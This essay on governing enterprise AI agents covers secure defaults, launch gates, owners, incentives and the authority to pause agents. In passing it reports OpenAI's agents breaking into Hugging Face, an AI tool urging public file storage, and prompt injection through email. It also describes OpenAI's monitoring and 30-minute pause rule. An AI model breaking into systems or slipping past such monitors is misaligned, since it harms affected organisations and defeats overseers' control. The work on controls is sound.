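The student experiments also tested whether a ready-made component helps. Half the students used Spring, a software framework with built-in support for storing passwords. Among students who stored passwords with some security, all but one of the Spring users scored six points, while those without Spring scored between two and six. But the students who hadn't been asked for security didn't use Spring's component. Because the component was optional, it helped only those who were already trying to store passwords securely.

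A secure default is a setting or shared component that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it. One team could build the credential proxy, outbound list and logging for all agents. Each new agent could then only write drafts, with no outside access, until its developers asked for more. This saves each team from designing the controls itself and makes good use of security staff, who are usually scarce. Google's *A Recipe for Scaling Security* notes that the company has vastly more engineers building products than securing them.

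Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, describe what can happen without such defaults. Marketing staff at the consulting firm Thoughtworks had used AI tools to build a prototype that assembled videos. While engineers were preparing it for wider use, an AI tool recommended making the prototype's file storage public, on the grounds that every company does it. The engineers refused. They also caught an account that could create access tokens far beyond what the task needed. They now recommend templates in which storage is private from the start, backed by automatic checks, because a developer or a model can ignore an instruction to be secure.

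### Google's results with web flaws and Android

Google has used secure defaults long enough to show results. One target was cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets attackers run code in another visitor's browser. Developers used to prevent it by cleaning every piece of untrusted text before displaying it, and one omission could expose the whole application.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google replaced risky browser functions with safe versions. If a developer uses a risky one, the build tools reject the program. Similarly, Google's database interface accepts only queries assembled from trusted text, such as text the developers wrote, so a visitor's input can't become a command.

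Google says a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year. By 2024, the total across all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits, and some of those flaws came from older components that Google had exempted. A small team maintains the shared code for many thousands of developers.

Google began writing new parts of Android in the programming language Rust, while leaving much of the older code in place. Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for example after releasing it for another use. The number of memory vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities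 fell from 76 to 24 per cent over the same period. In 2025 the share fell below 20 per cent.

If these counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, the total fell from about 290 to at most roughly 200. The number of other vulnerabilities probably rose from about 70 to perhaps 150. More code or more thorough searching could explain the rise, but a secure default removes only the kind of flaw it covers.

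*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million in Android's older languages. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and researchers have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large gap. The flaw was in code where developers had switched off some of Rust's checks, as they do for about 4 per cent of the Rust code. A separate protection in Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

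### Why agents may not improve as much

A compiler can enforce these rules because programming languages define exactly what counts as a command. As the NCSC warned, a language model does not distinguish commands from other text, so no equivalent check can guarantee that it will ignore an instruction in an email. Designs such as CaMeL instead enforce rules outside the model, which makes the system somewhat less flexible.

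Google also controls its own code and can require every team to use the same tools. A company that buys agents from five vendors may have five ways of handling credentials. Defaults are also harder to choose for agents. Hardly any program needs to read memory it has released, but a sales assistant needs to email strangers.

The approach should transfer best to the ordinary software around the model, such as the service that issues credentials or the proxy that limits outbound traffic. But when agents share that software, one mistake in it can expose all of them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

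### Slow reviews and shadow adoption

All this takes time, and employees may not wait. Clinton argues that refusing agents leads to shadow adoption, where employees use agents without approval and the security team can't monitor them and usually can't switch them off. Clinton attributes most shadow adoption to the slowness of the approved route. OpenAI also warns that difficult controls can push people towards less governed tools. Neither source gives figures, and surveys like Delinea's probably miss some shadow adoption because managers can't easily count agents they don't know about.

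In *The Agentic SDLC*, published by the US insurer GEICO, Jet Anderson (2026) argues that coding agents can revise a program hundreds of times a day, so a review at fixed stages may examine code that has already changed. Anderson would build checks into the coding agent's own work and keep human review for unfamiliar designs and high-risk exceptions. Fixed checks before release would remain as a backup.

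Jet Anderson also cites a finding that developers dismiss 65 per cent of the problems that AI reviewers flag, and concludes that such review has stopped working. That conclusion doesn't follow, because developers could be right to dismiss most of those problems. Another study cited in the same article found that nearly two-thirds of the warnings from a conventional code scanner were false alarms, and the same could be true of AI reviewers if they are about as accurate. The best automatic filter in one study removed 92.7 per cent of false alarms, but also hid 22 per cent of the real vulnerabilities.

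The usual advice is to make the approved route faster than the unapproved one. Suppose employees propose 100 agents a month and the security team can review 20. The backlog grows by 80 a month, and some employees will build theirs without approval. If 85 of the proposals fit a template the team has already approved, such as reading internal documents and writing drafts, those agents can start the same day. The team can then review the other 15 properly, though it still needs the authority to refuse dangerous ones. Anthropic does something similar for its compliance staff, who aren't engineers but can build agents on an internal platform where the security team can see them.

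The best measurements come from Android, where Vander Stoep compared Rust changes with C++ changes of similar size. The Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as those in C++. This wasn't a randomised trial, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. The comparison also leaves out the time developers spent learning Rust. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of Rust's improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, so a secure method may not be faster until people have practised using it.

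In a laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, two students tried to install a secure password library, ran into errors, and asked ChatGPT for a method that needed no installation. Both ended up with weaker protection. This supports making the secure option easy to use, but two students are too few to show how often difficulty has this effect.

The claim remains largely untested for agents. Koul and colleagues report that 150 people used their secured video platform during a hackathon but don't compare its speed with that of an unsecured one. Clinton doesn't say how long Anthropic's reviews take or whether unapproved use fell after the company made approval easier.

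The laboratories also benefit if companies accept the argument, because they sell the agents that would become the approved route. Clinton explains how Claude Cowork provides each recommended control, and warns that companies waiting for zero risk will lose out to those that adopt agents now. The article is more persuasive where Clinton admits a weakness, for example that Anthropic's formal audit logs don't yet capture Cowork activity. OpenAI's guide promotes the company's products less directly, but is also meant to help companies deploy more agents.

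A company could test the claim on its own staff by giving an approved template to a randomly chosen half of its teams and offering it to the rest three months later. During those months, it could compare how long each group waits for a working agent and how many unapproved agents appear in network logs and expense claims. It should also check whether the template's limits hold, because quickly approving unsafe agents would also shorten waits and reduce the number of unapproved agents.

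## Ownership, rewards and the power to stop a launch

A company can have safe templates and a good credential service and still launch a dangerous agent, because a manager with a deadline may be free to bypass them. To prevent that, the company has to change what that manager is responsible for, what it rewards her for, and who can overrule her.

### A named owner for each agent

Often nobody decides to accept an agent's risk. A product manager asks for an agent that can issue refunds, an engineer gives it a credential that works, and the security team hears about both after launch. Under a rule of named ownership, one manager must accept the risk in writing before anyone uses the agent.

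For the broad support agent, the statement could be short: "This agent can read every customer record and email any address. An attacker who fools it could take the whole database. I accept this until 1 March, or until we change its model or tools." The security team checks the facts, but the owner should be someone who controls the launch date and the budget, so that she can pay for a narrower credential if she would rather not sign.

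Ownership mainly addresses managers' short-term thinking. In the invented example, narrow credentials paid for themselves only after the first year, when the manager might have moved on. If an incident in the third year still counts in her performance review, even after she changes roles within the company, she has more reason to pay for narrow credentials. Ownership does less for the customers who bear most of the loss, because she can't accept a risk on their behalf.

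The evidence for requiring security sign-off is indirect. In *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016) spent a year studying a penetration test and its aftermath at a major software vendor. The developers became more aware of security, but lasting change was difficult where security was not built into how people communicated and worked together, for example through a dedicated stakeholder. This supports making someone responsible for security, but it does not show that requiring a signature lowers risk.

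A manager who signs 40 statements a month will probably stop reading them, just as people stop reading approval prompts. A company may also name a junior employee with no power to refuse as the owner, which only decides in advance who will be blamed. A useful check is how often an owner has declined to sign.

### Launch gates

Blocking a product is hardest just before launch, when the company has booked the marketing and only the security work remains. A launch gate is a condition a team must meet before it can release a product or start an internal run. If the company sets the criteria before development starts, people can debate them before they know which product will fail them.

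The criteria also have to be specific. For the support agent, one criterion could be that the database rejects the request when a tester uses the agent's credential to ask for another customer's record. Another could be that the on-call staff stop the agent in a drill. A condition such as "adequate security review" is much weaker, because a team that is late will count whatever review it had time for as adequate.

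The pause that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at the Critical level was a gate of this kind. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). People who wanted to continue had to show that the danger was absent. On 18 August 2026, engineers still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

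Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier, so the framework alone might not have led to the pause. OpenAI also wrote the framework, judges its own models against it and can revise it.

Gates can also fail simply because they stop engineers from working. *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes a researcher's eight months in a software company's development team. At management's request, the team added a tool to its automated build process that checked outside code for known vulnerabilities. The product already used many outdated packages, so builds failed and engineers couldn't merge their work. The team then turned the tool off by default and filed a ticket about the vulnerabilities. It might have kept a gate that rejected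 only new vulnerabilities, because engineers could have kept working while somebody dealt with the old ones.

### Authority to stop a running agent

A launch gate can't catch behavior that appears only after an agent starts running. In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule for that situation. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

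OpenAI's rule stops a run when an alert is unclear, while a rule that requires proof of harm would let it continue. Staff rarely have that proof early on. OpenAI's on-call staff didn't have it in June, when they let an evaluation continue after the alert.

Suppose a pause costs $50,000, while letting a real breach continue costs $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 per cent. If staff still think there is a 10 per cent chance after half an hour, they should pause. Nine out of ten such pauses will be unnecessary, at a total cost of $450,000, but the tenth will save the $5 million that a team waiting for proof would lose.

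Those nine pauses could also wear out the people who answer the alerts, and managers may start to press for a looser definition of a "likely violation". OpenAI doesn't explain who decides if the research team considers an alert false and the security team isn't sure. The rule is also slow compared with an agent, which can email a database to a stranger in seconds. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, and the decision can take another 30, so an agent could have an hour before anyone acts to stop it. Enforced limits therefore have to prevent irreversible actions, and the 30-minute rule is better suited to catching an agent that is still working towards one.

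Most companies don't seem ready to follow even this rule. In 2026, ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and govern IT, polled more than 3,400 such professionals. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 39 per cent didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 32 per cent believed they could halt one within an hour and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. It attributes part of the problem to confusion over who is responsible for AI. Among European respondents, 21 per cent believed they could halt one within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

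ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent of respondents had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly. So of the 32 per cent who were confident, at least 20 percentage points were people who didn't report having such a process. The poll included auditors and privacy staff, some of whom have no reason to know how to stop an agent, and it asked about AI systems in general. ISACA also sells training in managing AI risk. Still, a company whose staff don't know whether a shutdown process exists will lose time finding out during an incident.

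To stop an agent, staff may have to revoke its credential, cancel its running and scheduled tasks, and find somebody to take over its work. The person on call needs advance permission to do all this without asking the owner, who may be asleep or have a bonus that depends on the launch. She also needs to know that her managers won't punish her for a reasonable false alarm.

### Paying for security

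In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding only features draws effort away from security. The obvious remedy is to reward security as well, which requires something to measure. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tried this with 84 software engineering students in 14 teams. Automatic scanners counted the security issues in each team's code at intervals, and the researchers calculated:

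issue density = number of issues ÷ lines of code

improvement ratio = new density ÷ previous density

The whole team earned bonus marks if the ratio was below 1, and the lower the ratio, the more marks it earned. There was no penalty for a ratio above 1. The other teams had the same grading scheme, except that their bonus was for general code quality.

The teams rewarded for security had a significantly lower issue density, by about a third if the researchers used the usual form of their statistical model. That is encouraging for such a small reward, but 14 teams is a small sample, and the result was only moderately strong (p = 0.034). The students were also working for course marks rather than promotion.

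The measure is easy to game. A team with 20 issues in 10,000 lines can halve its issue density by fixing ten, or by adding 10,000 harmless lines. It can also leave easy issues to fix later and collect a bonus for them. Padding doesn't seem to explain the result, because the amount of code grew similarly in both groups. But employees who depend on a bonus for years have more time to find such tricks. The scanners would also miss an agent's most dangerous weakness if it lay in the access somebody had granted the agent rather than in the code.

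A count of closed tickets is a worse measure. In the first three months of the study by Tuladhar and colleagues, a security-trained engineer and a colleague worked through compliance tickets outside the team's normal plan, which people called "burning cycles". A manager who counted tickets would have seen steady progress, but the researcher saw no effect on how the team developed software.

Companies would do better to reward results that someone outside the team has checked, such as whether the agent's boundaries held against attacks the tester chose, or how long staff took to stop the agent in a drill. Promotion committees could ask which systems and data a candidate's agents can still access. This approach relies more on judgement, as Microsoft's did when it tied executives' bonuses to the board's view of their security work, and judgement can be lenient. But employees would find it harder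 to manipulate than a count.

### Showing the attack as well as the feature

A company can also make security work visible without paying for it. After those three months, the security-trained engineer wrote a threat model, a description of how somebody might attack the product, and asked the team to comment on it. He also introduced meetings where each engineer privately scored the risk of a vulnerability, and those whose scores differed had to explain why. When one engineer tried to settle a disagreement by adopting the others' score, the lead engineer insisted on a reason.

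The engineer and the researcher also built working attacks for several of the vulnerabilities. The engineer had reported some of these before without a working attack, and he said colleagues had shown no interest. This time the team discussed them. Of 15 new security tickets, eight were approved and six were added to a work plan.

Paying attention to security didn't guarantee time to work on it, though. After including a few security tickets in one plan, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets". New customer requests later delayed two of the security tickets. The researcher also helped find and demonstrate the vulnerabilities, so a team without that help might have made less progress.

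After showing managers an agent's new refund feature, an engineer could submit a malicious ticket asking for somebody else's refund. The managers would see whether the payment system refuses the request or pays it. This helps make successful security work visible, which it normally isn't. Somebody outside the team should choose the attack, because the engineer can pick one she knows will fail.

### An error budget for agents

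Reliability engineers use an *error budget* to settle arguments over whether to release new features or improve stability. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains, but once it runs out, they work on reliability instead.

The email company could adapt this to its assistant. It might define a boundary violation as any completed action outside what the user's task authorised, such as reading a folder the task didn't need. Managers and engineers would agree in advance on a limit of ten minor violations per quarter. After the eleventh, the team would stop feature work until it had fixed the causes and the assistant had passed its boundary tests again. A serious violation, such as sending a customer's mail to an outsider, would stop feature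 work immediately.

If the assistant normally has six minor violations per quarter and they occur independently, the team has about a 4 per cent chance of exceeding the limit through bad luck. If a new feature doubles the rate to 12, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. The budget would miss about a third of such changes in the first quarter, but it would rarely stop work when the underlying rate had not risen.

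The budget gives managers a reason to act on a distant risk, because a team that exceeds it loses features this quarter. However, violations are hard to count. Customers complain when a service is down, but nobody may notice that an assistant read the wrong folder, and a team can stay within its limit by looking less carefully. A separate team should therefore count the violations and test how reliably it detects them. If it deliberately triggers 20 harmless violations and the monitoring catches 15, six recorded violations suggest that about eight occurred. An executive may waive the limit for an important launch, but she should do so in writing and become the owner of the risk.

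### After the consultants leave

Companies often try to change a team by bringing in experts. In *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller and colleagues (2017) followed a software development group during and after such a consultancy to see whether it changed the group's routines. The consultants tested the group's product, reported vulnerabilities and gave security training.

The group's members understood security better, but they dealt with the reported vulnerabilities as part of stabilising the product and went on developing features as before. They acknowledged that something needed to change, yet defended the organisation that prevented it. *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, by Weir, Becker and colleagues, puts the group at about 15 people and summarises two reasons for the failure to change. Pressure to add functions took attention away from security, and the group's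 way of organising work had no place for a goal like "improve security". The consultants had been asked to challenge and teach the group, not to advise it on changing its routines.

Türpe and Poller (2017) explain in *Managing security work in scrum* why this may be common. Scrum, a widely used way of running software projects, is designed to fulfil explicit requirements and maximise business value. Security is often an unstated requirement, and fixing bugs alone can't meet it. An agent team might fix the injection vulnerability a consultant demonstrated and then give the next tool another broad credential, because nobody had listed narrow credentials as part of building a tool.

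### Six hours of workshops

Weir and colleagues wanted a cheaper intervention that didn't need a security expert. They interviewed 15 specialists about what had worked for them, then designed workshops and tried them in three organisations. Each team spent six hours in sessions over about three months. The first session aimed to interest developers in security. The teams then worked out who might attack their product and how, and met again to follow up. The workshops took 24 to 58 hours of staff time per team, plus about 15 hours for the facilitator.

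Developers in one team had thought of security as improving their own code line by line. They then realised that their customers were one another's competitors, so mistakes in user permissions were a serious privacy problem. They also added an automatic check for vulnerable outside components. A second team, which trained students for IT jobs and knew little about security, started considering threats at the beginning of projects. The third team's security was already good, and the researchers found no identifiable improvement in its product or process, though members said they communicated better.

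After a year, the first team still used the component check, though the list of vulnerable components had never been empty. It had stopped regularly studying common web flaws because it had no time to fix what people found. The second team had made threat exercises part of the training for new students and added security to its code review form. The third team didn't respond to requests for another interview.

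Weir and colleagues call this proof of long-term improvement, which seems too strong. They had no control group, the lead researcher ran the workshops, and they recorded which practices teams adopted but not whether attacks became harder. The first team's customers had also begun asking stricter questions about security, which may be why the team kept doing the check. But the workshops required so few resources that even a modest benefit would justify them. The practices that lasted had mostly become part of ordinary work, such as building the product or reviewing code, while the regular study needed time that nobody had set aside.

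### Security champions

A security champion is a developer who promotes security within their own team. Companies like having champions because a few security specialists can't attend every design meeting. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) studied a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. They assessed the teams' practices against a published scale and interviewed 15 champions and developers.

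Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that management and the company's security experts gave them too little support. The researchers conclude that secure development takes more than appointing champions. A study of five teams in one company can't establish how often champions succeed, but the complaint makes sense. If a company judges a champion on features and gives her no time for security, she has the same incentives as before her appointment.

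The security-trained engineer in the study by Tuladhar and colleagues did better in a similar role, with management's backing and the skill to demonstrate attacks. He still sometimes proposed solutions that didn't fit the product, despite more than 18 months on the team. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes an unnamed company that chose champions for their interest instead of their job title, trained them at different levels and involved them in building security tools. Another company restarted its programme but still struggled to keep its champions. These two company examples are practitioners' accounts of their own field, so they are more useful for ideas than as evidence.

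### Learning from alerts that caused no harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose monitoring shows that the narrow support agent requested a record outside its case and the database blocked the request. The control worked, but the team would learn more by investigating than by closing the alert. It could ask why the agent made the request, what would have happened if the database hadn't blocked it, and which other agents have no such limit. It might find that an internal reporting agent uses the same tool with a credential for the whole database.

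Managers can also learn about risk much faster from near misses than from incidents. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every serious incident. In the invented example, the riskier agent, with a 10 per cent yearly chance of an incident, would then average five near misses a year, and the safer one, with a 4 per cent chance, would average two.

If a manager starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely and then counts five near misses, she should put the probability that hers is the riskier kind at about 83 per cent. An incident would have raised it only to 71 per cent. If she counts only two near misses, the probability that hers is the safer kind rises to 76 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent if all she knows is that the year passed without an incident.

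Now suppose there were five near misses, but employees hid three because they feared blame. She counts two and concludes that the agent is probably safe. Blame discourages reporting because the person who admits a mistake suffers the consequences, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Even a game can embarrass people enough to discourage them. One team that Weir and colleagues studied secretly appointed a "saboteur" to introduce security flaws, to see whether reviewers would catch them. After a colleague made a genuine mistake, somebody accused them of being the saboteur, and the team eventually dropped the exercise.

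Secrecy also prevents learning. A member of another team complained that the organisation's security staff shared incident details only with people who needed to know, so developers couldn't learn from them. A company can publish what happened without naming the person involved. US aviation goes further by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

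A company can protect people who report honestly and still punish someone who hides an incident or deliberately disables a control. It should keep near misses out of the error budget, because if reporting one brings the team closer to losing its feature work, colleagues will have a reason to keep quiet.

### Start-ups, large companies and AI laboratories

The same practices take different forms depending on how many agents a company runs and how much it can spend.

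| | Start-up | Large company | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A founder | The manager who controls the launch | A leader for each research run, as well as each product |
| Gate | A few boundary tests | Standard tests, with review of unusual agents | Capability thresholds for training and release |
| Stopping an agent | Anyone on the team can revoke its credential | On-call staff who practise regularly | Continuous monitoring and paged teams |
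| Rewards | An attack in every demonstration | Promotion criteria and error budgets | The same, extended to researchers |

A start-up can hold a few workshops and write down how to revoke a credential, but it can't staff a security team around the clock. An error budget won't help it much, because with only one or two violations a quarter, most changes in the count will be due to chance. The founder is also a poor judge of whether a launch should pass its security check, since she accepts the risk and badly wants to launch. A large customer that insists on running its own test can provide some of the independence she lacks.

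A large company has enough staff to separate those roles, but it may lose track of who owns what. Owners change jobs, and an agent can outlast the project that created it. The company could set each credential to expire unless a current owner renews it, so that an agent stops working if nobody takes responsibility for it. Staff would need a warning before a credential expires, or they may find out only when something like a payroll run fails.

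AI laboratories are best able to adopt something like the 30-minute rule, and they need it most because their agents may have abilities that nobody has tested. But a laboratory that stops a launch loses time to its competitors. In August, Axios reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter on "pacing" their work, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. It would be easier for a laboratory to keep a launch on hold if its competitors had agreed to the same threshold for stopping and somebody outside the companies could check who had reached it.
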